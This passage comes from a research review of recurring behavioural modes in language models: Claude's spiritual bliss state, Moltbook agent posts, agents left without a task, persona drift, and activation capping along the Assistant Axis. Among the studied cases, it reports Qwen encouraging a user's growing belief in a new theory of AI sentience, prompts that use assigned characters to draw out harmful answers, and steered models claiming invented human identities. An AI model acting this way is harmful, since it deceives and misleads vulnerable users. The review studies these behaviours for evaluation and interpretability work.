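| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
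| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

One o3 agent began with ant colonies and proposed an algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It worked out the mathematics on a toy example, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by stepping through the code in text. A Gemini agent predicted that its first action in the next cycle would be to message the operator. Instead, it read its stored description of itself and recorded the failed prediction as an exciting discovery. An Opus 4.1 agent started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after all its planks are replaced. It ended with the idea that limited time gives its existence meaning.

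Three models followed a single pattern in all three of their runs. If the same 18 labels were shuffled at random among the runs, three or more models would do this only about 1 per cent of the time, so the choice of model probably matters. The rates for individual models are much less certain. Three runs out of three is compatible with a true frequency as low as 29 per cent, so Szeider's description of some models as "deterministically" adopting one pattern is too strong.

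The low temperatures, between 0 and 0.2, would tend to make repeated runs alike, but Grok 4 still produced all three patterns at 0. The boundaries between the patterns are also unclear. Szeider defined the patterns using the same runs he then sorted into them, and he notes that the Grok agent he classed as a builder, which designed a simulation of emotions, had philosophical undertones. Readers who didn't know the model names could sort the runs again to check his labels.

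The operator may have influenced the results. Sonnet agents sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, Opus agents 7.7 and Gemini agents 5.3, compared with 2.3 for GPT-5 and 0.7 for o3. The agents that sent the most messages never built projects. When the Gemini agent asked about emergence, the operator supplied examples, which the agent then applied to itself. The Opus agent reflected on limited time after the operator replied that their exchange was not an infinite game "since I'm mortal". Runs without an operator would show how much of the philosophy depended on such replies.

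After the tenth cycle, Szeider swapped the model behind each agent, kept the agent's history, and asked the new model to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok's ratings averaged 1.0 after its own histories and 9.3 after Sonnet's, whereas GPT-5's never averaged above 3.7. An inherited history can therefore change some models' descriptions of themselves much more than others'. Researchers could use the same swap to test the patterns, by having GPT-5 continue one of Opus's runs for ten more cycles and checking whether it keeps philosophising.

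The results partly match those from self-interaction. All six Claude runs examined the agent's own nature or workings, but none of the six OpenAI runs did. When Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 talked to copies of themselves, consciousness was the most common topic. The builders' notes used labels such as "v0.1", much like GPT 5.2's versioned contracts.

It is harder to tell whether the bliss ending also occurs in agents. Szeider's account of the Opus 4.1 agents mentions no mantras or exchanges of emoji, but only 32 per cent of Opus 4.1's self-interactions ended in bliss. If the ending were equally common among these agents, there would be a 31 per cent chance of not seeing it in any of three runs.

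### Five kinds of post on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents, built like Reddit, that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, software that wakes a model at intervals so that it can read, post and comment. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, collected 41,300 posts from the site on 5 February, about a tenth of the total. They embedded each post and used k-means to sort the embeddings into between three and eight clusters. Five clusters gave the highest silhouette score, 0.624, and each received a name:

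- Degen Trader: seeks quick profits from trading.
- Self-Modder: tunes and rebuilds technical systems.
- Chaos Agent: probes the limits of systems and institutions.
- Loyal Companion: looks after relationships and group harmony.
- Existentialist: discusses meaning and existence.

Amin and colleagues' silhouette score of 0.624 indicates much clearer separation than the 0.066 that Ko and Geiping found between models. But Ko and Geiping had subtracted topic from their embeddings and Amin and colleagues had not, so the clusters of posts may mainly reflect what agents write about, such as trading or existence.

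Spam could also have raised the score. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) classed 58 per cent of the raw posts it collected in the site's first 12 days as automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. Amin and colleagues removed common words and very short posts and split long ones, but these steps would leave most repeated posts in place. Near-identical posts have almost the same embedding, so they form very compact clusters. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) clustered 226,938 posts with UMAP and HDBSCAN and got 158 clusters instead of five. One of the 158 consisted of 118 copies of the same slogan.

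The second separation figure has a different problem. GPT-4o used the posts in each cluster to describe a typical agent, and Amin and colleagues then compared the 62 statements in these descriptions with the same posts. The average similarity was 0.71 for a statement's own cluster and 0.35 for the others. This gap shows that GPT-4o summarised the posts faithfully, but not that the five types exist. Posts set aside before the clustering would have provided a better test.

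Amin and colleagues also had five simulated agents, one for each description, discuss whether agents should act without permission. Software matched 33 of the 44 messages (75 per cent) to the right description, compared with 20 per cent by chance. It matched only three of the Existentialist's nine messages correctly. The Existentialist is the type closest to the consciousness talk seen between copies of Claude, and Amin and colleagues suggest that its cluster may not be distinct enough.

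The clusters group posts, not agents, so one account could appear in all five. To show a mode, an agent would have to stay in one cluster for many posts in a row. Li's analysis suggests that agents generally don't, because posts by the same author had very little in common.

### Consciousness in a simulated forum

The February 2026 post on attractor states also maps Moltbook posts, and reports a central cluster made up mostly of talk about consciousness. Such posts were among the most upvoted on the site. The post also describes a small simulation, built from Moltbook's main prompts and a subset of its data, to see whether similar talk would develop in long threads.

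After about 20 turns, the Claude agents turned to consciousness. Two of them, called Nex and Sable, wrote about a cosmos that was learning to be aware of itself through conversations like theirs. All four published messages end with a version of the phrase "one conversation at a time". The theme resembles the cosmic unity of Claude Opus 4's bliss state, and the repeated ending resembles OLMo's farewells about the harbour. But the author doesn't report the number of runs or any results for other models. The Moltbook data may also have introduced the subject, which researchers could test by removing every post about consciousness from the starting data and rerunning the simulation.

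Slow drift within threads can't explain most of the consciousness talk on Moltbook. According to Li, 88.3 per cent of it appeared in posts that opened a thread, and 93.8 per cent of all comments were direct replies to a post, so few threads could have come near 20 turns. An agent might still have drifted over many separate posts if its software kept the earlier ones in context.

### Human operators and assigned characters

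Anyone who runs a Moltbook agent can tell it what to post, so a popular subject may reflect the operators' interests. Li tried to use timing to distinguish posts prompted by people from those agents made on their own. An OpenClaw agent left alone typically wakes every four hours or more, while a person can prompt it at any moment. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. Regular gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give about 0.1, while irregular gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 3 hours and 20 hours give well over 1.

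Li treats accounts that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and those that scored above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 per cent fell into the first group and 54.8 per cent into the second, and the rest were unclear. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates from posting patterns and statements in profiles that people steered only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters.

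Li's measure can mistake an autonomous agent for one that a person is prompting. Agents don't have to post each time they visit the site, and one that posts at random on a fraction *p* of its visits will score about √(1 − *p*). It would have to post on more than three-quarters of its visits to count as autonomous. The site's 44-hour shutdown in early February could also raise an agent's score. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 48 hours would score about 1.5, unless the calculation left out the long gap.

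Li mainly checks the measure against what happened after the shutdown, when every account had to log in again. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But he also reports a high share of autonomous accounts over the next three days, which he attributes to scheduled agents resuming before their operators did. The two explanations conflict, so the shutdown gives only limited support to the labels.

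Li then traced six subjects that had drawn press attention, including consciousness and the crustacean religion Crustafarianism, to the first account that posted about each. None was clearly autonomous, but Li could classify only four of the six accounts by timing. If 15.3 per cent of accounts are autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time.

Posts about consciousness also fell from 10.2 per cent of the total before the shutdown to 4.0 per cent afterwards. Li takes this as a sign that the posts depended on human effort. But tens of thousands of agents posted for the first time over the same period, so the share could have fallen even if the original agents' interests stayed the same. Comparing the same accounts before and after the shutdown would avoid this problem.

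An agent that writes about its identity may be following instructions or playing an assigned character, even when no person is prompting it. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which operators specify an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. OpenClaw's default personality file begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." It also encourages the model to have opinions. Moltbook's instructions suggest subjects for posts, and Li found that 1.37 per cent of posts matched a suggestion about life as an AI.

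Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, measured how much personality files matter. They ran 13 agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions per agent, and varied the personality file, the model, or the rules on autonomy and memory.

| What varied | Shortest average message | Longest average message | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
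| Personality file | 9 words | 261 words | 28 |
| Model | 92 words | 216 words | 2.3 |
| Rules on autonomy and memory | 66 words | 93 words | 1.4 |

The personality file had by far the largest effect on length, partly because the researchers chose extreme characters. The terse agent's file, for example, told it to speak rarely. Each version was also tested with only one agent, so the differences between versions include ordinary variation. The control agent's prompt mentioned its personality file, but the prompt for the agents with other models did not, so those agents differed from the control in both model and prompt. Still, the result is a strong reason not to attribute a forum agent's style to its model without seeing its files.

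Memory had no consistent effect on how widely agents posted. Of the two agents told to check each action carefully, the one with memory posted in four communities and the one without posted in 11. Of the two told to act freely, the one with memory posted in eight and the one without posted in five. It is therefore unclear whether memory makes a forum agent more likely to get stuck on a subject.

A comparison with people is also missing. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), which studied claims about identity on Moltbook, calls the lack of a human baseline its most important gap of this kind. People on AI forums also discuss machine consciousness, and upvotes may reward it there too. Researchers could remove the human operators by running a closed copy of Moltbook. They could give several models the same neutral personality file, add the "becoming someone" line in half the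 runs, and start every run from the same threads. If Claude agents still wrote about consciousness more than other agents did, the model would be the likely cause.

### Audits and monitoring of real use

For the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic screened 250,000 conversations between early testers and an intermediate version of the model, using Clio, a tool designed to group conversations and report totals while protecting users' privacy. Anthropic found signs of distress in 1,382 conversations (0.55 per cent) and of extreme happiness or joy in 1,787 (0.71 per cent). Distress mostly followed users' repeated attempts to push the model past its limits. Happiness was most common in creative collaboration and philosophical discussion.

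If the screen flagged every case of the bliss state as extreme happiness, the state appeared in at most 0.71 per cent of these conversations, compared with about 13 per cent of the audits. But the testers may have used a different version from the one audited, and their conversations may have been much shorter than the audits, in which a Claude-based auditor took the person's place. The figures suggest that the state was rare in real use, but they don't show whether a person's involvement prevents it.

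The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes an audit measure of "spiritual behavior", which Anthropic defines as unprompted prayer, mantras or spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. An AI investigator carried out about 3,200 investigations of each model, and each investigation received a score from 1 to 10. The published figures are averages, which don't show how often the behaviour occurred. An average of 1.09 could mean that 1 per cent of investigations scored 10 and the rest scored 1, or that 9 per cent scored 2 and the rest scored 1. In the first case, the model would rarely enter the mode but would enter it fully, while in the second it would only occasionally use a spiritual phrase. Publishing the share of investigations above a fixed score would make the results much more useful for tracking a mode.

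Anthropic also labelled the emotional tone of about 40,000 Opus 5 conversations on its chat site, claude.ai, and about 40,000 in its programming tool, Claude Code.

| Tone | claude.ai | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 51.4% | 17.7% |
| Neutral | 44.8% | 79.9% |
| Negative | 3.8% | 2.4% |

The 51.4 per cent can't be compared with the 0.71 per cent for Opus 4, because the first includes any positive tone and the second only extreme happiness. Comparing them would suggest that joy increased 72-fold, which is probably false.

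Anthropic attributes the positive conversations on claude.ai almost entirely to finished projects, technical successes, personal coaching, and business or legal work. The only other group, 5.9 per cent of them, covers users' achievements and "curious questions". None of the groups has a spiritual theme, so bliss is not a common source of positive tone, but it could still be a rare one. If it appeared in 0.5 per cent of conversations, there would be about 200 cases in the sample, and a grouping tool could easily place them under a broader heading. Searching for the bliss state by its original definition would test this better than any measure of mood.

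### Spiral personas around GPT-4o

GPT-4o's ritual "spiral" style appeared first in conversations with users, and a reader of the February post then passed it on to a fresh copy of the model. This is evidence that the style can spread from conversations with people to conversations between models. It doesn't show how often users encounter such a persona.

Transcripts that users choose to publish can't provide that rate, because people tend to share the strangest ones. Researchers would need a random sample, possibly a very large one. If the style appeared in one conversation in 10,000, they would have to examine about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one case. For each case, they should record who first used the ritual language, and whether saved memories or personal instructions had already introduced it. They could then replay the user's messages to another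 model. If that model also adopted the style, the user's wording would be a more likely cause than anything specific to GPT-4o.

A fixed definition of the mode is important here too. Claude Opus 4 sent thousands of spiral emoji in one self-interaction, but sharing that symbol with GPT-4o doesn't mean it was in the same mode. The definition would need to cover the features that readers noticed in GPT-4o, such as a named character, ritual commands and recurring talk of breath and stillness.

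### Repetitive loops in working agents

The clearest first-hand record of a loop during a task comes from Opus 5's training transcripts. In some of them, the model repeatedly settles on an answer and then reverses it within one reply. Anthropic counts transcripts with at least ten such reversals. The share of transcripts that met this threshold never exceeded 4 per cent during Opus 5's post-training, but it passed 10 per cent early in the post-training of the previous version, Opus 4.8.

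In one example, Opus 5 found two defensible answers to a probability problem, 1/3 and 2/5. It changed its mind 30 times, with outbursts such as "WHY IS THIS SO HARD", before committing to one. The swings between the two answers look like a limit cycle, but the model eventually left the loop, so it was at most metastable. The example also shows that a model can get stuck even when it has a clear task and no conversation partner.

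Behaviour in training may differ from behaviour in deployment. The nearest published figure from real use is for "repeated errors requiring user correction", which made up 40.1 per cent of negative conversations on claude.ai, or about 1.5 per cent of all conversations on the site. The label covers both one error made five times and five different errors. Researchers could count true loops with a stricter rule, such as the same tool call with the same result five times in a row. They could also apply the ten-reversal rule unchanged to the records of deployed agents.

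Moltbook is a poor place to look for such loops, despite its repetition. Li found that four accounts had written nearly a third of all comments. When more than one of them commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. This pattern looks like an operator's script, which can repeat an action indefinitely, regardless of the model's tendencies.

### Modes seen in more than one setting

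The evidence differs greatly from mode to mode. In the table, "other settings" means anything except two chatbots in open conversation.

| Mode | Between chatbots | In other settings | What to measure next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about consciousness or the model's own nature | Several Claude models | Szeider's Claude agents and the simulated forum; Moltbook posts, with uncertain authorship | The rate among forum agents with a neutral character, compared with people |
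| Spiritual bliss | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | About 13% of Opus 4's audits | The rate in long conversations with people, by the original definition |
| Building and revising projects | GPT 5.2 | All six GPT-5 and o3 runs without a task | Whether the work stops once a user is satisfied |
| Ritual "spiral" style | GPT-4o, once a partner used it | Conversations with GPT-4o users, by one reader's account | The rate in a random sample |
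| Farewell loop | Claude, OLMo | A simulated user, but no real ones | The rate in long chats that users end themselves |
| Grok's capitals and escalation | Grok 4.1 Fast | A simulated user; not reported in Grok 4's runs without a task | The same version of Grok with tools |
| Repeated reversal of an answer | Not reported | Training of Claude Opus 4.8 and 5 | The rate in deployed agents |

Even the better-supported rows often compare different versions of a model. GPT 5.2 built systems with its copies, but Szeider tested GPT-5. The shouting came from Grok 4.1 Fast, but he tested Grok 4. The comparison is closer for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4, because Szeider tested the same versions that Anthropic had paired with their own copies. Since some modes went from almost absent to dominant between neighbouring versions of Claude, comparing different versions could hide a mode that carries over,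 or make one seem to carry over when it doesn't.

The setting can also keep a mode from appearing. People can close the window, so a farewell loop may never develop in ordinary chats even if the model still tends to answer every goodbye. To test that tendency, researchers could have people say goodbye three times in a row and record whether the model keeps saying goodbye, raises a new subject, or lets the conversation end.

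## Measuring modes inside the model and tracing them to training

Two models can fall into the same farewell loop for different reasons, even if their transcripts look alike. Researchers who have a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes as it writes. If the developer has published versions saved during training, researchers can run the same conversations on each one to see when a mode appears. Most of this work uses open models of moderate size. Only the developers could repeat it on Claude Opus 4, GPT 5.2 or Grok 4.1 Fast, whose modes are better documented.

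### Activations and directions

Each layer of a language model represents every token in the context as a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A direction is another list of the same length. To measure how far the activations lie along a direction, researchers multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. The sum is called the projection. For example, with two numbers per list, the activations (3, 4) have a projection of 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 on the direction (0.6, 0.8), while the activations (4, −3) have a projection of 0.

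Chen and colleagues (2025) used directions to measure character traits. They start with two opposing prompts, one asking for a trait such as sycophancy and the other for its opposite. The model answers the same questions under both prompts, and an LLM judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the requested behaviour. They then average the activations for each group and subtract one average from the other to get a persona vector. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) describes and adapts this method.

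A persona vector might accompany a trait without influencing it. Researchers check this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model writes. If adding a sycophancy vector makes the answers more sycophantic, the vector has some influence on the behaviour. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports Chen and colleagues' finding that system prompts, examples in the context and training data can all strengthen or weaken the same vectors. Researchers could therefore use one measure to track a trait through a conversation and across versions of a model.

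Researchers could build vectors for modes in the same way, for example by subtracting the model's average activation on single goodbyes from its average activation on farewell loops. A classifier that reads only the text might detect the loop just as well, but the internal measure would be worth the extra work if it rose several turns before readers could see the loop coming.

### A map of personas in three open models

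Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied a similar method to whole characters, using Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. With help from Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, including a consultant, a gamer, an oracle and a hive. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under five different prompts, giving 1,200 answers. One question asked how the model viewed people who take credit for others' work, because a blunt character and a diplomatic one should answer it differently.

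An LLM judge separated answers that fully adopted the role from those that played it but still identified as an AI, and removed answers that didn't adopt the role at all. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations at a middle layer of the model over every token of the remaining answers. A role could produce one vector for full adoption and one for partial adoption, so they got 377 to 463 vectors, depending on the model.

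The characters differ in relatively few ways. In a principal component analysis of the role vectors, between 4 and 19 components accounted for 70 per cent of the variance. The most important component was almost the same in all three models, and the characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between models. Characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan lay towards one end, and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant towards the other.

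The models' default character lay almost at the consultants' end, 0.03 from the edge on a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1. It was far from either end on the other nine leading components. This suggested that characters, as these models represent them, differ mainly in how much they resemble the default assistant. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations of the default character minus the average of all the fully adopted roles. The higher a reply's projection on this axis, the closer it is to the default.

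The axis measures distance from the default but can't identify which mode a model has entered. In Qwen 3 32B, for example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant. The components of the persona map also explain only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations during ordinary chat, and the rest probably reflects content and sentence structure. A mode that consists mainly of a format, such as GPT 5.2's numbered versions, could barely show up on this map.

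### Steering along the Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues tested the axis on 50 roles that are close to the Assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. Without steering, the models usually played these roles while still describing themselves as language models. With slight steering away from the Assistant, they often took on the character's identity. For example, Qwen was asked where it came from while playing an economist. Without steering, it named its developer, Alibaba, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

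When steered, Qwen tended to invent a human life for itself, Gemma more often took on a nonhuman identity, and Llama did both about equally often. Under very strong steering, Llama and Gemma shifted to a theatrical character and wrote mystical, poetic prose.

This resembles the late phase of Claude Opus 4's self-interactions, but that doesn't show that Claude reaches that state in the same way. Strong steering forces activations into a range that ordinary conversation may never reach. Claude's mysticism also grows out of warmth and gratitude, which are typical of an assistant. Anthropic could check by measuring the projection during the conversations. The state would be a departure from the default character if the projection fell as the spiritual language appeared, and an extreme form of that character if the projection stayed high.

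The contrast between the helper and the mystic seems to predate post-training. Lu and colleagues used the axis from post-trained models to steer two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. They gave the base models unfinished sentences such as "My job is to" and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions describing supportive professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and significantly fewer describing spiritual or religious purposes. A base model has not been trained to play an assistant, so this association presumably comes from its pretraining text.

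### Drift in different kinds of conversation

Persona drift is a model's gradual move away from its default character during a conversation. To measure it, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play users. Each simulated user held 400 conversations of up to 15 turns with each open model, 100 each for coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophy about AI.

The projections fell slightly in the coding and writing conversations but stayed within the Assistant's usual range, while they fell much further in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened for all three open models and with all three simulated users, so it is unlikely to depend on one particular pairing. Real people, however, might not push as steadily as a model instructed to discuss AI consciousness.

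Lu and colleagues also grouped the user messages by meaning. Replies were close to the default after requests for checklists, technical explanations or edits. Projections were low after messages that disclosed emotional distress, asked for writing in a particular voice, pushed the model to reflect on its own workings, or demanded an account of its experience. When copies of Claude talk to each other, they often open with questions about experience. Self-interaction may therefore begin with messages that tend to move a model away from its default, but Lu and colleagues did not test self-interaction or Claude.

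Coding doesn't always keep a model near its default character. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long sessions as coding agents and found drift in models from several developers. Some models drifted almost immediately, others after tens of steps, and one hardly at all. They changed mainly in their tone and in how they described their identity. Lu and colleagues' coding conversations lasted at most 15 turns, which is too short to show most slow changes. They also differed from agent sessions, in which the model reads a great deal of program output that no user wrote.

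### Why drift persists

A model might stay away from its default because each reply starts from where the last one left off, or because the other speaker keeps sending messages that move it away. Lu and colleagues' regression results bear on this question. They embedded about 15,000 user messages per model and used each embedding to predict where the next reply would lie on the Assistant Axis. They also tried to predict how far that reply would be from the previous one.

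The predictions explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change from the previous reply (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends most strongly on the latest user message, not on its previous position.

Two simplified models show how far these numbers support that conclusion. In both, each message has a "pull" towards or away from the Assistant. In the model without memory, a reply's position is the latest pull plus random variation. The model with accumulation also adds the previous reply's position.

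| | No memory | Accumulation | Lu and colleagues' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R² for position | 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.53 | 0.53 to 0.77 |
| R² for change | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The no-memory column assumes a correlation of 0.55 between the pulls of neighbouring messages. Such messages tend to be alike, so the latest one is a poor guide to how much has just changed. The accumulation column assumes many 15-turn conversations, with a constant pull within each and random variation that has nine times the variance of the pull. Its higher figure applies if the length of the conversation so far can also be inferred from the embedding.

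The model without memory fits better, but the accumulation model comes close to the bottom of the observed range. Part of the high R² may also reflect the subject of the whole conversation rather than the effect of one message, because an embedding easily distinguishes a coding question from a confession, and the two kinds of conversation have different average positions. Lu and colleagues could separate these effects by repeating the regression within each kind of conversation and adding the previous position as a predictor.

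In a standard chat, anything that persists from one reply to the next must do so through the text, because the activations are computed from it. What remains uncertain is how much older messages matter compared with the latest one. In self-interaction, each copy's reply becomes the other's next user message. A mode may therefore last because both copies keep sending the kind of message that produces it, without any inner momentum. **This is an inference from Lu and colleagues' results, and they did not test it.**

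*ContextEcho* offers some indirect support. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens just before the next turn largely restored the usual assistant tone. Compacting the context, which replaces older messages with a shorter version, did not reliably restore it. Evidently, recent text can affect style more than a long history does, and a drifted style can persist after most of the original wording is gone.

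In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, by contrast, Qwen began a conversation in an assigned role far from the Assistant, and the user then asked mostly for practical explanations. The projection rose back to the Assistant range, but only after several such requests. If only the latest message mattered, the first request should have been enough. Lu and colleagues describe the return as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". It fits the term, but one conversation can't show how reliably it happens.

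Steering would allow a more direct test. Researchers could steer one copy of the model into mystical language for five turns, stop, and have it recompute its activations from the text alone. If the mystical language continued, the text would be enough to sustain it. They could then replace the mystical messages with neutral ones, starting with the most recent, to find which ones sustain the mode. Researchers can also control the strength of steering more precisely than the strength of ordinary disturbances to the text.

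### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues also tried to prevent drift with activation capping. The software monitors the projection on the Assistant Axis and intervenes only when it falls below a chosen minimum:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *h* is the list of activations, *v* is the axis scaled to length 1, *h* · *v* is the projection, and *τ* is the minimum. If the minimum is 2 and the projection is 0.5, the formula adds 1.5 units along the axis to bring the projection up to 2. If the projection is already 3, nothing changes. Ordinary steering pushes every reply by the same amount, including those already close to the default.

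The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. The minimum was the 25th percentile of projections in a large sample of default and role-playing answers, roughly the Assistant's average. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that used an assigned character to draw them out. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. But Lu and colleagues chose the settings using the same kinds of tests, so the benefit could be smaller on new ones.

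They also replayed the user's side of several conversations that had gone badly. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's growing belief that they were uncovering a new theory of AI sentience. With capping, it hedged appropriately and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour. Because the user's messages stayed the same, the difference must come from capping or random sampling. Repeating the replay several times with and without capping would distinguish the two.

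Nobody appears to have published a test of capping on self-interactions. Such a test could divide a catalogue of modes into two groups. Capping should weaken modes that depart from the Assistant, which may include mystical language. It should have little effect on modes made of ordinary assistant behaviour, which probably include GPT-4o's lists of steps and the polite farewell loop. If capping also removed the farewell loop, this division would be wrong.

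### Traits that form early in pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues looked for the origin of persona vectors in OLMo 3 7B, an open model with many published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. They used 17 checkpoints from pretraining and studied four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour. Base models don't reliably follow system prompts, so the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue stories about what Alex would do.

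Usable vectors appeared after 0.22 per cent of pretraining. They could have formed earlier, but the method can't detect them until the model can write coherent text. The earliest vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to those at the end of pretraining, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Adding the earliest vectors to the finished assistant still strengthened the traits. The "evil" trait reached full strength early, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

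Post-training reduced the effects of these directions without replacing them. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example replies, weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell at the next stage, when the model learned from pairs of replies with one marked as better. The final stage, reinforcement learning with rewards for checkable answers, reduced them only slightly further. A second open model, Apertus 8B, showed similar results to OLMo.

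The study shows that post-training acts on traits the model already has, but it doesn't trace any mode to training. The four traits don't include mystical language or endless planning, and a trait in one answer is different from a pattern that lasts for 30 turns. The only published comparison of modes across training stages is much less systematic.

### OLMo at successive stages of training

The February 2026 forum post ran its five open invitations on several checkpoints of larger OLMo models, with 32 billion parameters. Some checkpoints came from a version that answers directly and others from a version that reasons first. The rows below include both, so they don't form a single continuous sequence.

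| Stage | What copies of the model did |
|---|---|
| Early supervised fine-tuning (step 1,000) | Repeated lists of ways to help, followed by growing chains of postscripts |
| Late supervised fine-tuning (step 6,000) | Repeated whole paragraphs word for word; all five runs locked into exact two-message cycles |
| Preference training | Wrote programming tutorials, a fantasy story with a developing plot, and plans for a festival |
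| Early reinforcement learning (steps 50 and 500) | Discussed physics, gene editing and glowing squid |
| Late reinforcement learning (step 2,300) | Exchanged quiet "zen" messages in four of five runs |
| Final models | Discussed varied subjects, with some farewell loops |

The loops from supervised fine-tuning had almost no content. In one, a copy replied that it had no personal desires, and its partner thanked it for its understanding. In another, a copy added one "P.S." after another to say that it was ready to help whenever its partner was. The messages offered help that neither copy took up. This is consistent with a training stage that teaches a model to sound like an assistant, followed by a conversation that contains no task.

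Preference training brought much more variety, possibly because people and automated judges rarely prefer a reply that merely repeats an earlier one. This is a guess, since the post doesn't examine the training data.

Late in reinforcement learning, the copies exchanged leaf emoji and lines such as "(I listen. I wait. I am.)". These exchanges clearly resemble Claude Opus 4's silent endings, but OLMo did not go through Anthropic's character training, so it is harder to attribute such endings to anything unique to Claude. An agreeable model may write this way when it has nothing left to add, or OLMo may have learned to do so from other chatbots' text in its training data.

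The sequence is uncertain because each checkpoint had only five runs. A mode that appears in four of five runs could have a true frequency from 28 to over 99 per cent. If no runs at an earlier five-run checkpoint had ended in zen, chance alone would produce a difference this large just under 5 per cent of the time. The author also compared many checkpoints, which makes at least one striking difference more likely. The example from the final released model is still quiet ("Yes. I'm here. Always."), even though the author found no single mode in the final models.

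The move from exact loops to varied subjects is much more convincing than the other changes, because all five late fine-tuning runs locked into loops. The other changes are worth testing again with 100 runs per checkpoint. Because the weights are public, researchers could also measure the Assistant Axis at each checkpoint to see whether the zen exchanges are far from the default.

### Competing explanations of modes

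The table sets out four explanations and what each would lead researchers to expect.

| Explanation | Proposed by | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Small biases grow through repetition | Scott Alexander in Astral Codex Ten | A faint tendency in single answers strengthens steadily, and its direction predicts the mode |
| Character training supplies the mode | Bowman | Different post-training of the same base model produces different modes |
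| The model falls back into base-model text | The author of the February post, as one theory | Modes resemble base-model output and become rarer as post-training continues |
| The conversation selects a persona learned in pretraining | An extension of Marks and colleagues' account | Modes resemble recognisable characters, and their directions already exist in the base model |

These explanations can all be true, and Alexander combines three of them. He suggests that Anthropic trained Claude to be friendly, compassionate, open-minded and curious, and that the most natural character with those traits is "kind of a hippie". In his account, Claude also takes on that character's other interests, which repetition then amplifies. As a parallel, he notes that Claude tends to call itself female if pressed, despite its male name, and attributes this to stereotypes about assistants. The argument is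 plausible, but he made it after the bliss state was known, and the same reasoning could have explained many other interests.

Amplification explains why a faint tendency becomes obvious in a long conversation. It is a weaker explanation for why Claude Opus 4's conversations moved from philosophy to bliss and then to near-silence. Fish was surprised that one tendency dominated so completely when Claude has many.

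The forum post *‘Spiritual bliss’ attractor state* suggests that the calm ending may arise because every turn makes the conversation simpler, more confident, more self-referential or harder to contradict. "Everything is one" would score highly on several of these, and a blank message is simpler still and can hardly be contradicted. If so, any two agreeable models should follow the same path, but a commenter objected that a GPT model reportedly preferred mathematics. Later observations of GPT 5.2's procedures and Grok's shouting strengthen that objection. General features of conversation may explain why pairs of models settle into a pattern, but not why the patterns differ so much.

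The same post expresses doubt that models simply prefer bliss, because Claude's choices between tasks suggest that it would rather do something useful, such as write a guide to building a cheap water filter. If preferences determined how the conversations ended, the copies of Claude should have written something like that guide.

Character training better explains the differences between models. Ko and Geiping describe a related view, in which a model without a human partner converges on the mode that training reinforced most. Comparing the OLMo checkpoints comes closest to a test, since successive stages of post-training produced very different conversations. Comparisons between Claude models are much weaker evidence because, as Bowman points out, the models differ in their pretraining, their data and the balance of their fine-tuning, so nobody can attribute a change in behaviour to any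 one of these.

A clean experiment would post-train the same base model twice, changing only the examples that teach character. One version might learn from warm, curious replies and the other from brief, practical ones. If the first drifted into philosophy and the second into planning, character training would be the cause. If both drifted into philosophy, the drift would have to come from the base model or the rest of the post-training.

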